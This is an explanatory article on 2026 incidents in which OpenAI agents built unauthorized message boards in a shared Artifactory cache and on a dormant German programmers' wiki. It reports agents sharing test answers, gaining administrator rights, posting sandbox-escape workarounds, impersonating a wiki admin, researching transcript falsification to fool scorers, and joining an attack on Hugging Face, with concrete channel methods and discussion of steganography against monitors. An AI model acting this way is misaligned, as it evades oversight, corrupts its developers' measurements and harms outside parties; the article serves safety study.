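# AI agents that set up their own message boards, wikis and servers

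## What the agents were, and what counts as a space of their own

In 2026, large groups of AI agents (language models that take actions on a computer) began leaving messages for one another in places nobody had set up for that purpose. Their developer had meant them to work alone. In the best-documented case, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13 on a board they had made inside Artifactory, a store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

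The other case came some weeks earlier, on a dormant German wiki for programmers. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents there, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. According to a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the edits began on May 24 with lists of links, jumped to about 13,000 in the week from June 16, and stopped on June 22, except for a last flurry on July 1 and 2.

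### Agents, runs and scorers

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model gets a task and writes text, some of which is a command that ordinary software executes. The result goes back to the model, which then writes again. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), a study in which researchers tried to break a handful of agents, uses nearly the same definition. There is less agreement about how much independence the word implies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tends to keep it for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line is not always clear.

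A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to shutdown. Two runs of the same model start from the same trained weights, but neither has a record of what the other did, and nothing from a run remains after it ends unless an outside system saved a copy. Before acting, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. The transcript of a run contains its actions, its outputs and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought. Most of the evidence about why agents joined the Artifactory board comes from the chains of thought in about 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed. Words like "believed" and "refused" are shorthand in this literature. Shapira and colleagues use them to describe observable behaviour and self-reports, and make no claim about inner experience.

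The model's commands run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which limit what code a model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world. For some tasks, OpenAI also turns off internet access. But OpenAI let its agents install software through Artifactory. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to stop different users from communicating through it. That made it a shared store, a system that several runs can reach and that keeps what one of them writes. Caches and wikis can also be shared stores. A developer can isolate every sandbox from the others and still leave a shared store that all of them can reach.

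An automated program called a scorer determines whether the agent has passed. In ExploitGym, the test behind the Artifactory board, each agent receives a piece of software with a specified vulnerability. It must use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a flag, an arbitrary piece of data that serves as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability does not allow a break-in, which the test's makers had not noticed. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, though unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible. Agents also have to guess what the scorer checks. Many on the Artifactory board guessed that it would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not.

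### Why developers launch thousands of copies and want each to work alone

Copying a trained model takes little computing power compared with training it, and developers use the copies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an evaluation, the developer tests the model without changing it, to learn what it can do and what safeguards it needs before release. A single attempt is poor evidence for this, because the same model can fail a task once and pass it the next time.

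The ExploitGym experiments that OpenAI started on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. If the experiments used all 898 tasks in the set, even 20,000 agents would mean about 22 attempts per task. An agent that looked around could therefore find other runs working on the same task, which the agents called "exact duplicates".

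A pass rate measures a model's skill only if the runs that passed did so independently. If one run finds an answer and twenty others copy it, the pass rate measures how well answers spread between runs. In training the effect can last longer, because a run that passes by using a copied answer is rewarded partly for copying. Hammond and colleagues describe a related difficulty called credit assignment, where several agents are learning and it can be unclear whose actions produced a good or bad result.

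Communication between agents is not wrong in itself. For a fraction of its samples, OpenAI turns on tools that let a model delegate work to other agents and talk with them. But it wants agents isolated in most of its training and evaluation settings, and the agents in both of the main cases did not have permission to talk.

### Three tests for a self-created space

After the wiki story broke, volunteers went looking for more sites and kept finding them, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported. Whether a given find belongs with the two main cases depends on a definition, because agents now write in all sorts of places and often do so by invitation. A self-created space is a place where agents exchange messages and that no developer or user provided for that purpose. It has to pass three tests:

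- Nobody provided the place for these agents to communicate in.
- Agents other than its founder use it.
- That use departs from what the developer intended.

A case can meet one test and fail another. Suppose a developer tells several agents to cooperate on a program, and they start leaving remarks for each other in the code. The developer got the cooperation they wanted, but nobody had provided the code as a message channel. If agents instead swap test answers through a delegation tool the developer supplied, they are using a provided channel for something the developer did not want.

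| Place | Nobody provided it for these messages | Other agents use it | Use departs from the developer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory board | yes | yes | yes |
| German wiki | yes | yes | yes |
| Moltbook | no | yes | no |
| Discord server in *Agents of Chaos* | no | yes | mostly no |
| Notes file that one agent keeps for itself | yes | no | usually no |
| Wiki that agents edit on a user's instructions | no | sometimes | no |

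Moltbook, a Reddit-style social platform that admits only AI agents, is by far the largest of these. People built it and launched it in January 2026 so that agents could post there, however odd their posts may be. Shapira and colleagues report 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, more than two thousand times the number on the Artifactory board, though registering involves much less than taking part.

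The Discord server is harder to classify because things went wrong on it. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents a virtual machine each, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service where the agents could talk with their owners and in some cases with one another. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks probing them. Unsafe practices spread from agent to agent, and one agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had told it. So agents can harm one another even in a space that people built for them and watch over.

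These agents also showed little initiative. Their software woke them every 30 minutes by default and let them schedule their own work, but they rarely did so and tended to ask their owners for instructions instead. Founding a message board unasked takes much more initiative, though the comparison is loose because the Discord agents ran on other models and had no test to pass.

Of these cases, the notes file changes category most easily. OpenClaw, the open-source framework in the same study, gives each agent a long-term memory file and daily logs to write in and reread. If only that agent reads and writes them, they are a notebook. But OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when an agent left a note or file in an external system, usually as memory for itself, and other agents noticed it. The notebook becomes a self-created space when a second agent treats the note as something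 to answer or build on. Agents could also see one another's package installations in Artifactory before any of them had tried to communicate, but those records don't count as a self-created space because they only recorded activity.

Wikis raise a different difficulty because people set them up to write to one another. The German wiki still passes the first test, which concerns what someone provided *to the agents*. Its owners opened it to programmers, and the researchers who found the posts believe that the agents had permission to read the web but not to write on it. But when a user tells an agent to update a project's wiki, the user has provided the place and asked for the edits, even if another user's agent later changes the same page. If the two agents began trading messages there that neither user had requested, the page would become a self-created space.

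Users and developers can also want different things. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign across several agents to get past safeguards, which no model developer wants. But the hackers, not the agents, divided the work, so the case counts as misuse by people rather than a space the agents created.

### Open messages and hidden ones

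On the board and on the wiki, agents mostly wrote in clipped but readable English. The messages stayed out of sight because nobody expects a conversation in the directory names of a package store. In OpenAI's made-up but representative example, an agent uses the last part of a web address to answer one question and ask another. Anyone who looks at the page that lists such addresses can read the message.

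Steganography instead hides a message inside ordinary text, so that a reader with the text in front of them still misses it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others in which one model had to encode a secret so that another model could recover it but an equally capable overseer saw nothing wrong. GPT-4 got its message across undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%; GPT-2 could not do it at all. Success rose markedly when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These are all old models, so the percentages are of little use for judging current ones, but the finding that stronger models did better is probably still useful.

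Open messages and steganography call for different defences. An overseer has to find where open messages are posted. Finding the text is not enough with steganography, because the message is hidden inside it. Hammond and colleagues mention rewording a model's output while keeping its meaning, which might destroy anything hidden there. But they caution that watermarks, a closely related technique, have proved surprisingly hard to remove this way.

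A contributor to *Expertium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that if developers keep shutting agents' open message boards, it may at some point become easier for agents to hide messages with steganography. The contributor agrees that people closing a channel now and then would exert too little pressure for that, but worries about automated monitors of the chain of thought, which can catch attempts in training far more often than people could. No experiment backs this argument yet, but it is a reason to count incidents of open and hidden messaging separately.

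### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how closely their objectives match.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. In one of the report's experiments, a model trained on American driving rules pulled right for emergency vehicles and a model trained on Indian rules pulled left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

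Conflict here means that agents with overlapping but not identical objectives end up with an outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, so some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. By this definition, agents that empty a shared fishery are in conflict even if they never fight. In GovSim, a benchmark that tested 15 language models on managing a common resource, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

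Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, as when firms fix prices. Hammond and colleagues use the word more loosely for AI, to mean unwanted cooperation. Intent may be hard to ascribe to a simple system, and the agents need not be rivals who ought to be competing. Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted to one another at drivers' expense.

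The Artifactory board and the German wiki both fall under collusion, although the agents' objectives fit the scheme less neatly. Hammond and colleagues define identical objectives as identical preferences over outcomes, as with teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Agents that each want to pass their own test have only similar objectives. They are not competitors either, since one agent's pass takes nothing from another's. The harm falls outside the group, on the developer whose measurements are spoiled and, in July, on Hugging Face. There was also miscoordination within the collusion on the board, where one post quoted by OpenAI complained that other agents' constant updates were blocking a queue.

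Whether the definition of collusion should include secrecy is open to dispute. The LessWrong post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* starts from a passage in the METR and Redwood report, which says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. The post points out that people call it collusion anyway, though nobody would say that friends planning a surprise party had colluded unless the guest of honour hated the party. On that view, the word mostly expresses an observer's disapproval. The evidence about motive is weak in places, since it draws on an AI agent's scan of the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues call the agents they used for analysis "often-unreliable". They also found agents researching ways to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer. It therefore seems better to leave secrecy out and define collusion as any cooperation for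 an advantage that the developers did not intend.

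## How a message board formed inside OpenAI's systems

OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes in Artifactory for about eight weeks before they started the message board that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Eric Wallace, a technical lead on OpenAI's alignment team according to SC Media (2026), and security engineer Michael Dalton described this earlier period on August 5 at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI covered the same events with more dates in a technical report on August 26.

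Wijk and colleagues did not check either account. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data they saw dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the history of May and June. Several news outlets also reported it, but they relied on the same talk, so their stories aren't independent confirmation.

### The first boards, in May and June

On May 8, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on documents in Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent kept looking for a way to get the documents and tried to make Artifactory fetch them. This failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file into Artifactory. The report also lists a file from April 20, the earliest that OpenAI knows its agents wrote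 there.

The first message came on May 12. Another agent was missing a protein database file it needed for its task, and it reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have a copy. It left a note in Artifactory naming the file and asking anyone who found it to upload it. The agent did not expect much from this. When it considered leaving a note, it added "but likely no" in its chain of thought, which OpenAI quotes in its summary of the incident.

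On May 13, other agents exploring Artifactory began to find such notes and write their own. They did not have to break in, because the shared login OpenAI had given its agents for installing packages also let them write files.

Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* reports that agents from separate experiments both made and answered requests on the board. Some supplied files that others wanted, some began assigning work, and some left scripts so that another agent could continue where they had stopped. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet by getting Artifactory to make requests for them, partly using information from the board.

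*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on June 11 OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model, which had access to Artifactory and to whatever earlier models had written there. This model is almost certainly HPIM, because the technical report says that the research model behind most of the July activity trained while the unintended board and internet access existed.

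Outsiders have examined one piece of evidence from this period, a transcript that Wijk and colleagues requested. It records the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights over Artifactory, on June 26. The agent finds a bulletin board that agents on different tasks had made out of "properties", the descriptive fields that Artifactory attaches to stored items. So by late June agents had used at least two methods, files and properties. The transcript supports OpenAI's claim that a board existed before July, but it doesn't confirm how that board began.

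### The outage and the rebuild

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. On July 5, OpenAI's security staff found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A new installation of Artifactory was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. It started with an empty cache, so the messages were gone.

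At the same time, OpenAI also removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the kinds of request agents could send to Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's later summary, the messages were lost as a side effect of the rebuild. The technical report adds that the people leading the response did not know about the board or did not grasp what it meant. Press accounts, however, make it sound as if OpenAI set out to close the board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company cleared the board and patched the flaw by July 6, and then believed it had fixed the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes OpenAI discovering the messages and revoking the agents' ability to post.

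The later version is probably closer to the truth. It is more detailed, and it does not make the company look good, since some of OpenAI's responders had connected a security alert to an improvised message board as early as June 27. It also fits the repairs, which addressed a break-in. The new instance was harder to take over, but all the runs still shared it and could still write in it.

OpenAI approved the restart of its cyber tests on July 7. Wijk and colleagues date the ExploitGym experiments to July 8 in their summary, but the earliest transcripts they studied begin at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By six minutes past midnight, agents were reaching the internet through the new instance, after three failed attempts on July 6.

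### Why a package repository could carry messages

Artifactory stood between the sandboxes and the public sites that distribute software. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory fetched it from outside and put a copy in its cache, so that the next request would be faster. The cache looks much like the folders on a personal computer, with directories inside directories. Messages could travel through it because of three features:

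- All the runs used the same instance.
- An agent could create a directory in the cache and choose its name, with no more than the minimal permissions needed to install packages.
- An agent could list the directories that other agents had created.

An empty directory can still carry a message in its name, which anyone who lists the cache can read. It is as if the staff of an office could not send each other letters but could all label folders in the same filing cabinet.

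The May boards had mostly used the contents of files. Directory names worked even after OpenAI removed the shared login, because Artifactory accepted requests to create these directories without a login. Removing the shared login closed the old method but left the three features in place.

Messages had to stand out from the many other files in the cache. OpenAI copied the relevant part on July 20 and found about 20 million files and directories. Most were traces of agents trying to reach web addresses or move data, usually to cheat on cyber tasks. From a first look, Wijk and colleagues think that fewer than 5% came from ordinary package use. About 1.2 million entries, or 6% of the total, had names beginning with "zz". The agents' usual tool for listing the cache sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so these came first. The board's founder may have got the idea from a repository called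 "zzhacked" that it happened to see in the cache.

Names also had to be short, so agents sent a file by encoding it as text, cutting it into pieces and creating one directory for each piece. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, or about 180 entries per file. That is why the store's more than one million "zz" entries held only about 70,000 distinct messages and files.

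### From an impossible task to a call for help

The agent that founded the main board later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It was trying to make Artifactory reveal source code or other information that might help it, not to talk to anyone, when it noticed that it could create directories in the cache. It made several test directories to see how it could use them.

About seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible. The bug it was supposed to exploit affected output that the rest of the target program discarded, so nothing an attacker put there could lead to the flag.

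By then the agent had also noticed that many others were using the same Artifactory instance. "Could communicate via cache names!" it wrote in its chain of thought, adding that some of them might be solving the same task or a related one. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8 it created a directory with this name:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

The name contains a call for help, the target program, the bug's number, the reason the agent was stuck (no part of the program "consumes" the output) and a request for ideas.

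OpenAI's technical report dates the first write to the new board to 16:01 UTC, seven hours before the message that Wijk and colleagues treat as the beginning. The two times may well describe different steps by the same agent. If PHASEONE10841 discovered that it could make directories seven hours before it asked for help, it made its first test directory at about 16:00. OpenAI would then be dating the board from the first directory, and Wijk and colleagues from the first message. Neither report makes this connection, so this explanation of the difference is a guess.

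PHASEONE10841 did not know that another board already existed. By 17:00 UTC, other agents in the same experiments had begun to communicate through a different part of Artifactory. They asked it for made-up discussion pages on a site that hosts software projects, and wrote their messages as the names of these pages. Artifactory kept the names in its cache, where other agents could find them. The surviving messages from this board discuss how to work out the flags, although some may date from after the main board opened.

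The older board had a five- or six-hour lead, but the new one soon overtook it. Wijk and colleagues do not explain why. The new board may have been easier to find or to write on, or it may have attracted a few active agents early and so become more useful to everyone else. Within an hour of the founder's request, an agent called c03220 suggested on the new board that agents could probably calculate the flags from public information, a useful idea for nearly everyone taking the test.

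The two boards show that the agents would probably still have had a board if PHASEONE10841 had never run. On the same day, agents in these experiments found two separate ways to leave messages, in addition to the files and properties they had used in previous months.

PHASEONE10841 did not realise how much it had contributed. When replies and new posts appeared, it reasoned in its chain of thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

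### How fast the board grew

Other agents found the board much as its founder had found the cache. An agent that could not exploit its target often thought to download another version of the software or look for instructions, and Artifactory was the obvious place to try. When it listed the cache there, it saw the messages at the top. The agents most likely to find the board were therefore those already looking for a way around their task.

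Wijk and colleagues counted the agents and messages at several points. The last column of this table divides one by the other.

| Time since the first message | Agents | Messages, without files | Messages per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 | about 22 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 | about 26 |
| About 5 days (end of July 13) | about 1,200 | about 63,000 | about 53 |

Including files raises the last average to at least 58. The average for agents that wrote anything may be higher, because the 1,200 agents appear to include some that only read.

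Growth slowed during the first night. Agents posted about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours and about 255 an hour in the next three, when only 23 new agents joined. The big increase came later, after OpenAI had launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11. So growth seems to have depended heavily on the supply of new agents rather than on the conversation's own momentum.

The number of messages per agent still roughly doubled between the sixth hour and the fifth day. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and those that stayed could keep posting. The agents had also learned to automate part of the work, and by July 13 the board held more than 3,000 log entries posted by scripts. The average also combines very uneven activity, since a few coordinators sent hundreds of assignments each while other agents may have visited only once.

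At its largest, the board involved at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched. According to the technical report, agents were more likely to take part when they had a harder task and when they spent longer reasoning about it.

The board also lasted longer than the runs that had built it. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent appeared with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The founder, which was running low on budget, posted a file of its notes for the new agent.

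Activity peaked on July 11, when most of the traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because they had not seen agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. The remaining agents kept posting, but the board was much quieter by the end of July 13.

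These counts are fairly reliable for such a messy event. They cover one part of the cache, and OpenAI estimates that part held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory during that period. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, looked for the runs that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, so the hours may be slightly off.

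### Which models took part

HPIM accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that other models contributed a little.

Sol's share of the whole board looks somewhat higher. OpenAI searched for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's location and prefix, and found 1,074 from HPIM (about 90%) and 122 from Sol (about 10%). Neither pair of figures shows which model was more likely to join, because the figures also depend on how many runs of each model OpenAI had launched and how long it let them work.

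The two models are of comparable scale, but OpenAI had trained HPIM to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Only a small number of employees used HPIM, while Sol was already available to the public, though in these tests it ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. An ordinary product model could therefore also find and use the board, at least with those filters off. HPIM's training may still have made such behaviour much more common, but Wijk and colleagues could not test this because OpenAI had shut HPIM down after the incident.

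### Why newcomers understood the messages at once

The founder's first message would confuse most people because it leaves out what was being consumed and by what. When it appeared, there were no other messages around it for context. Yet agents that came across the board often seemed to understand such messages immediately and began posting in the same style.

Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared most of the context. They were copies of the same model, or of similar ones, working on the same or similar tasks. An agent that had spent hours on its own ExploitGym task knew how the test labelled its bugs. It had probably also considered whether its target program ever used the data that the bug let it corrupt, so "no consumer" described a familiar problem. Copies of one model may also tend to shorten a thought in the same way, which would make a message read much like the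 reader's own notes.

Once the board had some history, new agents could more easily learn how to use it. Early messages carried labels such as HELP, ASK, INFO and ANSWER, and many ended with the tag that a reply should use. A new agent could see hundreds of examples in a single listing. One agent worked out from the label `zzANSWER` that it was looking at questions and replies, then considered asking for help with its own problem.

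Training may have contributed too. If HPIM practised on tasks while the earlier board was in use, some of its runs probably read and wrote notes of this kind, and training may have rewarded them when the notes helped. But the earlier agents wrote plain text in files, so HPIM can't have learned all of the July format from them.

It is hard to say how much each of these explanations contributes. The investigators found the messages difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. But they shared neither the agents' weights nor their hours of work on the tasks, so their difficulty does not show which mattered more. One way to find out would be to give some early messages to another developer's model, once with an ExploitGym task and once without.

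Agents can communicate through a very narrow channel, which makes them harder to contain. A few words in a directory name could stand for a whole line of reasoning because the agent reading them had already been through it, so the agents did not need to agree on a code beforehand or exchange long explanations.

### What the wipe did and did not achieve

OpenAI says the rebuild of July 6 erased the old messages. Wijk and colleagues could not check this independently, but what they saw on the new boards is consistent with it, since the agents started again with basic questions and had to discover a way of communicating for themselves. They could no longer copy the techniques and credentials that earlier agents had shared through Artifactory. The rebuild also closed the route to administrator rights, which the agents did not regain until July 13.

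But it didn't delay the agents for long. The new instance had been online for less than three days when PHASEONE10841 posted its request, and OpenAI's cyber tests were not running for much of that time. Measured from the earliest transcripts, the agents took about 26 hours to start the main board and about 20 to start the older one.

The wipe affected only the store. The agents still had impossible tasks and still shared an instance where they could create names and read each other's. The model also kept whatever it had learned in training. OpenAI believes its models first picked up the habit from training with its delegation tools, and in rare cases carried it over to tasks where those tools were switched off. In one of the training runs that contributed to HPIM, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, while more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents,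 rose sharply.

This account is plausible, but the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It is also unclear how much the old board contributed. As far as OpenAI knows, the agent that wrote the first note in May had no earlier board to learn from, so an agent that is capable enough and stuck for long enough may come up with the idea on its own.

Events later in July suggest that the July 6 wipe was useful because it kept new agents from building on what earlier agents had left, if only for a couple of days. Nobody cleared the new board after July 13, and more agents found it. Wijk and colleagues saw signs of a later wave that picked up one of the first wave's conventions, though they did not investigate it. On July 19, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in readable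 parts of the cache, and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory again.

OpenAI went further the second time. On July 20 it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and cut off the research sandboxes' access to the service. It later removed Artifactory, the store that all the runs had shared, from that environment.

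## How agents turned public wikis into message boards

While some of OpenAI's agents were leaving notes in Artifactory in May and June, others were writing on the dormant wiki for German programmers, DSEWiki (short for Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki). The site is 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived. The main account is collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on September 4, 2026, along with most of the agents' posts. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The four researchers could read the agents' posts but not their chains of thought, so they had to infer the agents' reasons.

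### A timed test with read-only access

The agents had to look up figures on public statistics sites, such as wages in US census data. Each run usually got five questions in a row, each a variation on the one before. In an example from Von Arx and colleagues, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. Then it waited about 43 minutes without knowing what would come next, though it could keep searching and experimenting. From the second question on, it had only 65 seconds. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, found posts that mention deadlines of 17, 14 and 13 seconds.

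An agent that guessed the next question during the wait could have the figure ready, which may have been the purpose of the design. But an agent didn't need to guess if another agent had already told it the question. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses "cohort" to mean a set of runs that get the same task at about the same time. According to Cornelißen, later cohorts got the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent on its fourth question could tell an agent on its second what was coming.

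The agents had permission only to read the web, but some old wiki software accepts edits through the same kind of request that normally fetches a page, so they could also edit those wikis.

The agents' usual problem seems to have been lack of time, but some questions were hard to answer at all within the rules. Cornelißen describes one that required an OECD education figure to two decimal places. The spreadsheet that agents could download was less precise, and the sandbox blocked the request that would have fetched the exact number.

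### From link lists to messages

The first edits that Von Arx and colleagues found date from May 11, when agents tried to write on a wiki meant for testing. Agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on May 24 and carried on after a moderator cleaned up on June 2 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). A list of links helps the agent that wrote it, like the notes to self that OpenAI describes, but it also helps any other run with the same task.

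The jump in activity on June 16 came when the agents started addressing one another directly. About 13,000 edits followed over the next week, an average of roughly 77 an hour. De Marzo and colleagues count 505 new usernames on June 16 alone among the agents that worked on the test questions. Agents using 753 other usernames appeared on the evening of June 18 and posted links to a government dataset. These agents had no test rounds or deadlines, and none wrote on a page about a test question.

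On June 20 an agent posted a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed it had worked. The edits stopped on June 22, after agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. A last flurry of edits, on July 1 and 2, was about a different topic.

News reports disagree about how long the agents' activity lasted. Ars Technica gives six weeks, which fits the 40 days between the first and last posts on DSEWiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives roughly two months, which is closer to the 53 days since the first test edit. Most of the writing took place in a single week.

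### Why the counts differ

The published totals also differ. Cornelißen compared several and concluded that they count different things. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news, reports more than 15,000 edits, while ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000.

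| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | All the affected wikis known on September 4 | Von Arx and colleagues |
| Nearly 17,000 edits | DSEWiki only | ICTbusiness |
| More than 15,000 edits | DSEWiki only | Seetharaman and Satter |
| 14,666 edits | The published data, with 13,403 of them on DSEWiki | Cornelißen |
| 13,661 edits | The published data, minus accounts flagged as human and edits without a username | De Marzo and colleagues |
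| About 3,700 names | Names the agents gave themselves | Ars Technica |
| 3,099 names | The same, in the published data after those exclusions | De Marzo and colleagues |

The published data contain 1,263 edits from wikis other than DSEWiki. Adding these to the nearly 17,000 from DSEWiki gives about 18,000, so the two largest figures are consistent. Some outlets, including Ars Technica, attribute all 18,000 posts to DSEWiki, probably by mistake.

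The published data are smaller because they contain only saved text, and the wikis didn't save everything. DSEWiki, for example, reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters. The higher counts presumably come from server logs, which record an edit even when its text is gone. If so, the Reuters figure is a lower bound.

These figures don't give the number of agents, because a run could change its name and several runs sometimes used the same generic one. They also cover several kinds of activity. Only 1,201 of the 3,099 names wrote on a page about a test question, and those names made 5,929 edits, or 43% of the cleaned data. Much of the rest was link collections.

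### What the agents told one another

The agents filled 679 pages with questions and answers from the test, grouped by source. On June 16, an agent signing as GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 wrote that the third question was about Nevada and had a 17-second deadline. It gave the answer, 20,369, and listed the states in the order they came up, with Georgia and Arkansas before Nevada. Twenty minutes later, according to Cornelißen, another agent reported that it had 30 seconds for Nevada and had "answered 20,369 instantly".

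Many of these posts were for agents that had not started yet. A typical username made five edits over two hours, about the length of a run, but its pages stayed readable long afterward. Since an agent's memory ended with its sandbox, De Marzo and colleagues argue that anything one cohort passed to the next had to go through the pages.

Agents used other pages as notice boards for links and workarounds. Von Arx and colleagues found agents trying to work out the random seed behind the test to predict future questions. Some agents also set up regular signals to find out when they would be shut down.

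By June 19, an agent had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It warned the others and named a backup page, ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive, which the moderator would reach last. The precaution was probably unnecessary for most pages. Agents needed a page for an hour or two, and the median page lasted about fifteen days, although the moderator eventually deleted almost everything. At the end of June 22, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted and not recreated, but an agent that saw pages disappearing had no easy way of knowing this.

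### The work of cleaning up

The moderator was a volunteer who deleted pages by hand. At best he managed about 100 a day, by Cornelißen's account, while the agents created about 400. They also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and it had to be restored each time. A post by eChai Ventures, a network for startups, adds that after the first five days the moderator spent every evening for five weeks removing the rest. The source is weak, but the numbers are plausible, because the wiki still had 3,769 agent pages when the activity ended, and deleting them at 100 a day would take 38 days.

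The agents made about 4,580 pages in all. DSEWiki's front page gives the wiki's own size as 2,640 pages, built up since 2001. The agents' total seems to include pages on the other wikis, so comparing the two figures slightly overstates how much the agents added to DSEWiki.

Besides filling the site with text, the agents posed as one of the wiki's administrators, using an account with an almost identical name, the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. They also looked for security flaws in the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that description.

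Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Graz, Austria, hosts DSEWiki and several other affected wikis. The Austrian press calls DSEWiki his, but Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, say someone else operates it. They could not reach the operator, who spent hours cleaning up. Leitner told them by September 9 that OpenAI had not been in touch. He did not blame the agents and said responsibility lay with the people and organisations behind them.

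DSEWiki had been open to all for 25 years. On September 4, the day the story broke, Leitner posted a notice on its front page saying that editing now required a password from him.

### How the agents settled on one site

Agents can use a wiki as a message board only if they end up on the same one. These agents ran in separate sandboxes and could not agree on a wiki beforehand.

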